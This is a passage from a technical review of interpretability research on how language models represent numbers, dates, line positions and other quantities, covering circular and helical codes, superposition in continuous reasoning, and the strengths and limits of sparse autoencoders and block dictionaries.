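Momeni and colleagues point out that the onion and the spiral, both magnitude codes, are compressed tensor products. Each multiplies the filler and role vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the diagonal of the full table of products. The linear map W in DISCOVER can select this diagonal, so a network could pass the DISCOVER test with an onion code, with separate subspaces, or with something in between. McCoy and colleagues accept this. They claim that networks multiply fillers by roles and add the results, but they leave open which code of this kind a given network uses.

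### Several candidates in one vector

A language model that reasons by writing must choose one token at each step. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead uses its final vector as the next input. That vector could represent several candidates at once.

Searching a graph is a clean test of this idea. Suppose arrows run from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E, and the task is to decide which nodes can be reached from A. A written search has to follow B or C first and return for the other. A vector can simply be A + B + C after one step and A + B + C + D + E after two. If the node vectors are nearly perpendicular, a dot product with each one shows whether the node is in the sum. (Researchers call this superposition too, but here the point is that several alternatives are active together, whether or not the space is short of dimensions.)

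*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves by construction that weights exist for a transformer that searches this way. The first layer links each arrow to the nodes at its two ends, and the second extends the set of reached nodes by one step. The paper also reports that in trained models, the vector at step i had much higher dot products with nodes up to i steps away than with more distant ones, and the highest were for nodes at the edge of the search. This pattern held across different random starting points for training.

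*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) partly explains why training would arrive at such a construction, for a simplified two-layer transformer on the same graph problem. It proves that, under mild assumptions, a score measuring the strength of the model's local search stays bounded throughout training. Attention turns scores into weights exponentially, so a score that grew without limit could place nearly all the weight on one candidate, while a bounded score leaves some for the others.

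Language models pretrained on ordinary text behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) compared models trained from scratch to reason in continuous vectors, existing models fine-tuned to do so, and existing models used without further training. Only the models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates. In the others, the candidates collapsed into one or the model found a shortcut that didn't need them. The proposed reason for the collapse in models used without further training is that pretraining biases them to commit to a single token. Pretraining may therefore push a continuous medium towards a discrete code.

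The graph vectors also complicate the test of averaging the activations for 40 and 60. The average of B and C is a valid state for this network, but it means "B and C are both candidates" rather than representing a node between them. Even if a network makes sensible use of an average, an experimenter still has to determine what the average represents.

### Graded and near-discrete in one network

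Boleda (2025) argues in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* that language models use both symbolic and continuous codes because language needs both. English grammar has "is" and "are" with nothing in between, while no firm rule captures how "fast" and "swift" differ. Even grammar is not always strict, since "a group of students" can take either verb.

She argues that networks are capable of both because they use nonlinear functions. The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Raising its input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the input from 5 to 6 only moves the output from 0.993 to 0.998. The output therefore varies smoothly near the middle of the range and stays close to 0 or 1 at the ends, much like a switch. The gates of a GRU are sigmoids, and the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained use them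 in both ways. At size 1,024, individual gates shut sharply at particular positions, while at size 64 they all close gradually.

Boleda's evidence that trained language networks behave discretely comes mainly from grammar. In an older translation network, changing the value of a single neuron at the word "supported" switched the French verb from the past tense to the present. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, a set of attention heads completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some of the heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name.

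The examples are good evidence that parts of a network have identifiable grammatical functions, but weaker evidence about whether those parts use a discrete or continuous code. Boleda defines near-discrete behavior as a small part of the network having a causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. A neuron whose value rose smoothly with sentence length could meet that definition and still be continuous. To show that the tense neuron is discrete, one would have to set it to a series of intermediate values and look for an abrupt change in the output. The probabilities of the two tense forms would be better evidence than the translated verb alone, because the verb has to be in one tense or the other even if the signal behind it is graded.

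### From small networks to language models

A construction shows that a network could use a code, and experiments on a 64-number GRU can come close to showing exactly how that network uses one, but neither shows which code a large model has learned. In Csordás and colleagues' networks, changing the width changed the code even though the task and architecture stayed the same. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, the success of models trained from scratch depended on width rather than depth, and pretraining made an even bigger difference.

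Architecture also affects how many positions a network needs to pack into one vector. A GRU has to fit a whole sequence into one vector, but a transformer keeps a vector for every token. When McCoy and colleagues fitted ordinary transformers on the letter tasks, one letter and one role per vector were enough. To study how transformers pack several letters together, they had to build the version whose decoder receives a single vector.

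Large models might still use codes like the onion. Csordás and colleagues note that language models represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, so the pressure to compress may return. They suspect that onions could emerge in transformers but did not test this.

McCoy and colleagues began to test this directly in a large model, GPT-OSS-20b, which OpenAI released with public weights. They gave it arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical rewriting. For the part of each prompt that varied, they replaced the model's activations at every layer with the output of fitted tensor product formulas. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks. This required formulas that included the current token and all earlier ones in each activation, with roles such as "adjective modifying the object".

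They also edited single parts. For example, in a sentence like "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted "clever" in its old role and added it in a new one, and the model responded as if the spy were clever. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90% of the time on average. Editing only a word's own activations was usually enough to replace it with another word, but accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tried to move a word this way. This suggests that information about structure is spread over many tokens.

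This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses parts that recombine, at least on tasks with clear rules. We learn less from it about the internal structure of the parts, because the filler vectors could take any arrangement. The substitution would work whether the vectors for 3, 4 and 5 were unrelated or lay in order along a curve. The result also doesn't explain how the model finds the structure, because the researchers wrote the programs that assign the roles.

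McCoy and colleagues trained separate decoders to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation at the final period. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from the real activations and 96% from the formula's approximations of them. They conclude that the model realizes a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula removes the imperfections. That seems right but incomplete, because the formula is computed from the correct words and roles and so can restore information that the activation had blurred. The part of the activation that the formula leaves out could be noise, or it could be graded information that this decoder did not use.

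The stricter test with unseen pairs went well for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, but not for arithmetic. On arithmetic problems with two unseen pairs of digit and position, the substituted activations led to the right answer 43% of the time, even though the researchers had used these problems to tune the fit. A code with no shared parts could reach 50% by guessing which leftover digit goes where. The formula may have had too little data to fit, since the test removes three of the ten digits from each position. But numbers also have more order than the other fillers, which a graded code could use, and the model may not be treating them as interchangeable symbols.

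## The shapes that numbers, dates and positions take in language models

To see whether activations reflect the order of numbers, dates and positions, researchers run a model on inputs that differ in one quantity and average the activations for each value. They usually compare the averages using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plots along the top few directions show circles, helices and twisted curves. Researchers use the term "feature manifold" for such a curve or surface along which a quantity varies.

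### Weekdays and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. They counted a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude could fail the first condition, and one that combines dog breeds could fail the second. A circle meets both conditions because knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, and both coordinates are usually active.

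"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports that days, months and twentieth-century years lie on circles in GPT-2, and that days and months lie on circles in Mistral 7B. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

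To test whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, Engels and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the starting day. They moved the point on the circle, for example from Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

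Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to work out days and months. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Small transformers trained only on modular addition instead compute by rotating around a circle. For the day three days after Wednesday, this method would mean starting at Wednesday and turning three-sevenths of the way around.

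The researchers found this by searching each layer for a small subspace whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect. At the last token, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately up to the MLP of layer 18. Just after that MLP, they could swap the answer, but probes did not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

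Swapping activations between tasks showed what the model had computed. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a months prompt made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions unaided. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14, or oddly 114, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers, so the activation held the sum before the model wrapped it around the year. For month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the same method recovered the correct sum 63% of the time.

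Engels and colleagues' edits fit this account too. They changed the starting day, and that would change the answer whether the model rotates a dial or converts the day to a number. The edits show that the circle identifies the day, but they don't show how the model computes with it. (Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so Mistral may work differently.)

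### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent whole numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, the activations varied along a nearly straight line as the number grew, but they also had components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

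h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here a is the number and C is a matrix fitted to the activations. An ordinary helix, like a spring, combines a line with one circle, while this version combines a line with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The number 47, for example, is on the odd side of the period-2 circle, at 144° on the period-5 circle, at 252° on the period-10 circle and at 169.2° on the period-100 circle.

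To test the formula, they changed the first number in an addition prompt, then inserted the formula's vector for the original number. They measured how far this raised the score of the original answer. At the best layer for each method, in GPT-J:

| Vector inserted | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The top nine principal components | 6.13 |
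| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The circles accounted for most of the helix's effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. The formula is incomplete, however. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix scored 5.16 and the principal components scored 6.65, which suggests that the activations have further structure that other tasks use.

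Adding numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum, 432°, is the same angle as 72°, which represents 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token, and the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix of their sum. Later layers convert it into an answer.

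Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the angles, and the helix of the sum explained less in Llama than in the other two models. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, which form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group moves the activation on its own circle towards the angle of the sum. Zeroing all 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability towards neighboring answers, mixing up odd and even.

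A model that added numbers along a line instead would need to place them extremely precisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 normally means a typical error of about 1.6, enough to give the wrong whole number.

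### Digits on separate circles

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, it was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. When it was asked which of two numbers was larger and they differed in only one digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if the units differed, 3% if the tens did and 8% if the hundreds did. A model that relied on positions along a line should make the most errors when the units differ, because those numbers are closest together.

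Researchers trained probes to place each digit of a number on its own circle, with the ten possible values 36° apart. The probes read every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20%, and a probe that placed each number as a whole on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. Tokenization doesn't explain why digits can be read separately, since this works in both models even though Mistral splits numbers into digits and Llama has a single token for every number up to 999.

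Levy and Geva then edited one digit of a number in Llama by moving its point to the opposite side of the digit's circle. Doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An edit along a straight line produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit circles affect the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also uses other information about the number. Levy and Geva say that the model may hold several redundant codes, or that some information may have moved elsewhere in the model before the edit at layer 3.

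### Does the helix conflict with the digits?

For the units digit, the two findings agree exactly, because the helix's circle of period 10 is the units digit's circle. They differ from the tens upwards. The helix's circle of period 100 turns by 3.6° with every number, while a tens-digit circle stays still for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°:

| Number | Helix, circle of period 100 | Tens-digit circle |
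|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 49 | 176.4° | 144° |
| 50 | 180° | 180° |

The helix is therefore graded at this scale, whereas the digit code has separate states.

A digit probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a network stores digits or a helix. Given only the helix's circle of period 100, a probe could rotate every reading back by 16.2°, centering the numbers from 40 to 49 on the angle for a tens digit of 4. Every reading would then be within 16.2° of the correct digit, and rounding to the nearest digit tolerates errors of up to 18°. The probe would be right for every number even if the network stored no tens digit. Its mistakes would be more informative than its accuracy, because noise in the helix would cause errors mostly on numbers ending in 0 or 9.

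Rotating the circle by half a turn doesn't distinguish the two codes either. This adds 50 on the helix's circle and adds 5 to the tens digit on the other circle, which is the same change to the number.

Swapping part of an activation would distinguish a digit code from a helix. An experimenter would keep the components of the activation for 41 that repeat every ten numbers, which encode the final digit, 1, and replace its other number components with those of 49. In a digit code, the replacements contain only the tens digit, 4, so the result would still be 41. In a helix, they put the number near 49, so the result would be 51, the nearest number ending in 1. If the model used both codes, its answers might be split between 41 and 51, or vary with the layer edited.

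Neither the flips nor the helix patching makes this comparison, and the models' errors don't settle the question. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by exactly 10. The cause could be a wrong tens digit, or a slightly wrong position on the slow circle combined with a correct last digit. Most likely, both papers describe the same units code, and nobody has yet shown whether the tens are graded, discrete or stored both ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard decimal digits as a kind of generalized helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on.

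### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a line break. A model receives tokens rather than characters on a page, so it has to work out how full the line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line.

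The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the activations. After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. It would be easy to stop there and conclude that the model stores the count along a line. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. (Ten entries of a learned dictionary also cover the curve piece by piece, much as a sparse autoencoder divides up such shapes.)

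The model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. At the end of the line in the aluminum prompt, the researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a break, even when they edited only the six dimensions. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. These results don't show whether the model could state the count if asked.

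The mechanism that reads the count has three stages:

1. The model adds up the lengths of tokens to get the current count, and stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve.
2. Attention heads compare the two curves. Each head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset, and the head's query and key then match best when a certain number of characters remain.
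3. Later layers combine the characters remaining with the length of the word the model is about to write, and decide whether it fits.

The model uses several heads with different offsets for the second stage because one head is not enough. On a simple circle with 150 positions, being off by one character would lower the score of a perfect match only from 1 to 0.999. The score of a head that peaks a quarter turn away would change by about 0.04 for the same step, which is much easier to detect.

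For the third stage, the model stores the characters remaining and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we plot one against the other, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long. In our example, 8 characters remain, so " tin", with 4, lies on one side and " aluminum", with 9, on the other. A single linear operation can therefore decide whether the word fits, even though the model stores the count on a curve.

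### Why a curve beats a line

In the earlier comparison of codes, noise did less damage on a circle than on a line. Bending the curve into more dimensions helps further. With the same noise and the same limit on length, 150 counts could lie on a line from −1 to 1, or on a circle with 2.4° between neighbors. They could also combine this circle with one that turns five times as fast, in four dimensions:

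(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2, where θ = 2.4° × the count

| Code | Distance between neighbors | Readings exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.013 | 11% |
| One circle | 0.042 | 32% |
| Slow and fast circles | 0.15 | 87% |

The fast circle moves neighboring counts farther apart, and the slow circle separates counts that share a position on the fast one. However, some distant counts end up closer together. Counts that differ by 30 are at the same angle on the fast circle, so the distance between them is only 0.83, compared with 1.18 on the single circle. That is still much too far for this noise to make one look like the other.

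A circle that turned 40 times as fast would place neighboring counts 1.05 apart and counts that differ by four only 0.32 apart. Such a code would resist noise well, but similar activations would no longer mean similar counts. The circles of period 2 and 5 in the number helix have a similar tradeoff, and the slower components help restore the order of the numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues call the back-and-forth bending of the count curve "rippling". They argue, using a simple physical model, that rippling is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping values distinguishable. As a side effect, each of the 150 probes they trained, one for each count, responded most to its own count but also showed faint bands of response further away. In the four-dimensional example, a probe for 75 would respond partly to 45 and 105, because all three lie at the same angle on the fast circle.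 The trained probes had a typical error of 5 characters, so real counts are less precise than the example might suggest.

### How similarity of meaning becomes distance

Noise explains why a curve is useful, but similar shapes can also arise from the statistics of text. Suppose seven vectors of length 1 represent the weekdays, and the dot product of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week: 0.6 for neighbors, 0.3 for days two apart and 0.2 for days three apart. PCA then arranges the seven days in a perfect circle, whatever else is true of the vectors. This happens because when similarity depends only on distance around a cycle, the directions of greatest variation are sine and cosine waves around that cycle.

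With these numbers, the circle accounts for 66% of the variance between the days, so the plot leaves out about a third. The example also contains no times between the days. Seven words that occur in suitably similar contexts are enough to produce a neat circle.

Some evidence from language models supports this explanation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cite work by Karkada and colleagues in which symmetries in the statistics of text shape the geometry of activations. According to their summary, the distance between two values also reflects the model's uncertainty about which value applies. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, cite Prieto and colleagues' related finding that correlations in training data can produce circular arrangements.

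*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell et al., 2025) relates the geometry of activations to the structure of an underlying space of feature values. For weekdays, that space would be the cycle of the week, and for character counts it would be a line. Closer activations don't always mean more similar values. On the four-dimensional curve above, the straight-line distance is 1.48 between counts that differ by 15, but only 0.83 between counts that differ by 30. Measured along the curve, the counts that differ by 30 are farther apart. Anyone who claims that distance in activation space tracks meaning therefore has to specify which distance.

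The explanations from noise and from the statistics of text are compatible. Correlations in text could lead training to produce a circle, which later layers could then use to resist noise.

### What the plots leave out

The choice of inputs can make a manifold look cleaner than it is. Bhalla and colleagues found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colors in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. But the researchers used templates in which little besides the concept changed, so little else could appear in the plots. They also moved activations from one value's average to the next, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. They still call their use of the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

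Variation in natural text can also make a model's code for weekdays look continuous. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 short web excerpts, each ending in a weekday, and examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations for the day. The points for a single day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighboring days, so they spread into the gaps. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, they found that the excerpt's seven points had mostly shifted together. Subtracting this common shift left seven separate clusters, with a scatter of 0.23. The gaps had filled up because of the surrounding text and had little to do with intermediate values of the day.

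Time of day is the best candidate for a value between two weekdays, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral and found that "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next. They took this as a sign that the circle of weekdays represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with clock times and found the same pattern, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighboring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation due to clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day along the circle, the model's prediction of a train's departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. When they moved it the same distance along the out-of-plane direction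 that separates early from late times, the prediction changed by one to two hours. The model stores the time of day in a form that affects its answers, but almost at right angles to the circle.

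## What sparse dictionaries can and cannot reveal about format

Researchers don't choose in advance which features a sparse autoencoder finds, but its settings heavily influence whether the weekdays appear in its dictionary as seven separate entries (latents) or as something more like a dial. The dictionary is therefore not a neutral guide to whether the model itself stores the weekdays as separate symbols or as a dial.

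### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder converts an activation x into a list of strengths f, one per latent, and the decoder converts the strengths back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector, adds an offset and applies the activation function σ, which turns most of the results into zeros. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of D, by the latent's strength and adds up the results. Training sets E, D and the offsets b and c to minimize

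loss = |x − x̂|² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared error. S(f) is a penalty on the strengths, often their sum (the L1 penalty), and λ sets its weight. A dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B might turn the 4,096 numbers of an activation into 32,768 strengths, of which only 64 are nonzero.

Each design choice builds in an assumption about the code:

| Choice | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The decoder adds up directions | Features combine by addition |
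| Strengths are never negative | A feature is absent or present to some degree, and its opposite is a separate feature |
| The encoder has one layer | One dot product and an offset are enough to detect a feature |
| L1 penalty | The best explanation has a small total strength |
| TopK: keep the k largest strengths | Every input contains about the same number of features |
| JumpReLU: zero out strengths below a threshold | A weak enough feature is absent |

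Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the TopK rule, which needs no sparsity penalty. The L1 penalty makes strengths too small. If one direction is present at strength 0.8 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the loss for an estimated strength f is (0.8 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.75. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also attributes dead latents, which never become active, to standard penalties.

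A sparse autoencoder's code therefore has a discrete part, which latents are active, and a graded part, how strongly they are active. Training can put information in either part.

### One circle, two descriptions

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, with every angle equally common, and only one latent may be active at a time. If the dictionary has eight evenly spaced directions, a point at an angle t from the nearest one activates that latent with strength cos t, leaving a squared error of sin² t. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where it is sin²(22.5°), or about 0.15. With 16 directions, the largest error is about 0.04. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the limiting case, in which an unlimited dictionary with one active latent gives a perfect reconstruction but reveals no structure.

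If two latents may be active, three directions 120° apart are enough, because every point lies between two of them. The point at 30°, for example, is 1.15 times the direction at 0° plus 0.58 times the direction at 120°. (A one-layer encoder can't compute these strengths exactly, because it has one fixed formula per latent and the right strength depends on which neighbor is active. Four directions at right angles avoid the problem, since the strengths are then just the sizes of the two coordinates.)

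| Latents active at once | Directions | Largest squared error | What one latent looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.15 | A category covering 45° |
| 1 | 16 | 0.04 | A category covering 22.5° |
| 2 | 3 | 0, with an ideal encoder | A graded axis |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Half of a graded axis |

Sparse dictionaries are also ambiguous when the activations are discrete. If the activations sat at only seven points, one per weekday, two different dictionaries would reconstruct them exactly. One has seven directions with one active at a time, which look like categories. The other has four directions with two active at a time, which look like graded axes.

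How the error falls as the dictionary grows is more informative. With one latent active, seven well-placed directions leave no error on the seven points, so an eighth cannot help. On the full circle, seven directions leave an error of up to 0.19, and adding more keeps reducing it. Real activations would make this contrast less clear because the surrounding text scatters them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) studies a simple case of such scatter, with two clouds of points in 100 dimensions. It uses this case to examine over-splitting, in which a dictionary has more latents than the data has clusters. A sparse autoencoder with two latents found the two clouds, but with real activations nobody knows the right number beforehand.

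### How trained dictionaries divide up curves

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24, their directions spread around the circle and each latent was active on a shorter arc. Michaud et al. call this tiling. The loss kept falling until dozens of latents represented the circle.

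Four directions can already rebuild the circle, so the extra latents barely change what the dictionary can express. They must help by lowering the penalty, since with more directions, the same points need less total strength. If two neighboring directions rebuild each point exactly, their strengths add up to 1.27 on average with four directions, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

Latents that tile a common curve are not available for rare features, so a real dictionary could find fewer features. Michaud and colleagues modeled this tradeoff by assuming that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving n latents to a feature reduces its loss to n^−β. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the number of latents N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times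 as large finds five times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were discrete, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues measured the value of 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when they let the points' distance from the center vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably because an arc depends on a threshold tuned to one radius. A latent that is active within 22.5° of its direction at radius 1 is active within 62.5° at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5, so it no longer marks out a fixed range of angles. They think varying distances are the more realistic case, and call this the strongest argument that curves do not ruin large dictionaries. They leave the question open because nobody knows α or β for real networks.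 Heavy tiling should produce many latents with almost identical neighbors, but they found few in public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B. They found more in dictionaries for the image network InceptionV1, although some could be duplicates.

Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling in a language model. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then tested how many latents were needed to rebuild known curves, such as those for temperatures and years. The variance explained kept rising as the number of latents grew well past the curve's dimension. A fixed group of a few latents would have been enough if the dictionary had captured the curve as a unit. The latents responded to overlapping stretches of each curve, with a good deal of redundancy, which they call dilution.

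Most of the dictionaries for calendar years had latents that were active every ten years, alongside others that carried the decade. The ten-year pattern could come from a code with digit slots, but also from tiling a circle of period 10. Some of the apparent categories also come from the type of sparse autoencoder used. Around the circle of weekdays, a TopK autoencoder divided the space into wedges by angle, while an L1 autoencoder divided it with flat boundaries.

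A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, even if no single latent shows it, so Bhalla and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail. They recovered some of this geometry by grouping latents according to which ones are active together. Their method ignores how strongly each latent is active and estimates a coupling for each pair, which measures how much more or less often the two are active together than the rest of the dictionary would predict. Latents that jointly span a curve have positive couplings, while latents that tile it have negative ones. In Llama, the method regrouped the latents for temperature, for color and for political bias, and found a previously unknown curve for uncertainty in scientific texts.

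Tiling would also explain some common complaints about sparse autoencoders. Two training runs can learn different dictionaries because a curve has many equally good tilings, and steering with one latent can fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. This is a reasonable defense of sparse autoencoders, but it implies that single latents are a poor guide to format. Bhalla and colleagues describe their grouping method as a workaround until better dictionaries exist.

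### Dictionaries made of blocks

One way to avoid tiling is to let a dictionary entry have several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group directions into blocks and keep only the k blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. An active block's coordinates can take any values, including negative ones. The vector's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and its position within the block shows which value the concept has. The whole block must switch on or off together because, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains, if the method could select coordinates independently, they would become ordinary latents.

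On artificial data made by adding up known curves and surfaces, single blocks recovered their targets with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible 0.99, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder reached 0.53. This test favored the block method because the data matched its assumptions exactly. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a separate test with 128 features, half of them straight lines, in which blocks scored 0.77 and a sparse autoencoder of the same size scored 0.36. Grouping the sparse autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When certain features tended to occur together, grouping raised it only to 0.59, while the blocks stayed at 0.77.

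Jerpelea and Ananthram also found a milder form of the same problem with blocks, where some curves were split between two nearly perpendicular blocks. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. The researchers could not get dictionaries with blocks of different sizes to sort features by dimension.

Real activations come with no list of true features, so Fel and colleagues compared methods by how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks need fewer bits to identify what is active. Picking 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while picking 30 single latents out of 3,000 takes about 239. Larger blocks also leave less of the activation unexplained, but they have more coordinates to record. For the image model DINOv3, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. Even when blocks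 could use 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

That doesn't mean the average image concept is graded, because a three-dimensional block could hold either a smooth surface or a few separate clusters. Jerpelea and Ananthram found single blocks that covered up to three one-dimensional features. A clearer case comes from InceptionV1, which has a well-known family of neurons that each detect curved edges at certain orientations. A sparse autoencoder produces a similar set of narrow detectors, but one of Fel and colleagues' blocks covers all orientations. When they smoothly rotated an artificial curve through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. The part that went around once per turn made up 59% of its variance, and the parts that went around two and three times made up 18% and 12%. This is good evidence of a graded code, because the block's contribution followed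 the smooth change in orientation. But orientation is continuous in the world, unlike many of the things words refer to.

### The case for single directions

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that single directions are the right units and that researchers have made their dictionaries too small or too sparse. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions ("atoms") from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths, and that the directions overlap little enough for the strengths to be recoverable. They prove that the list is essentially unique if every combination of K atoms occurs with enough variety. Any other dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least K directions for some activations, and at least 2K if it contains fewer directions than the list.

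They also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should still learn the most common ones. This gives predictions to test, and they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into a single vector:

- Common latents should survive as dictionaries grow. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% and 69% in the two models had a close match in every larger dictionary.
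- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for the directions that PCA found.
- Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features. Recovery at every level of three hierarchies, such as countries and their cities, was best in the two largest sizes.

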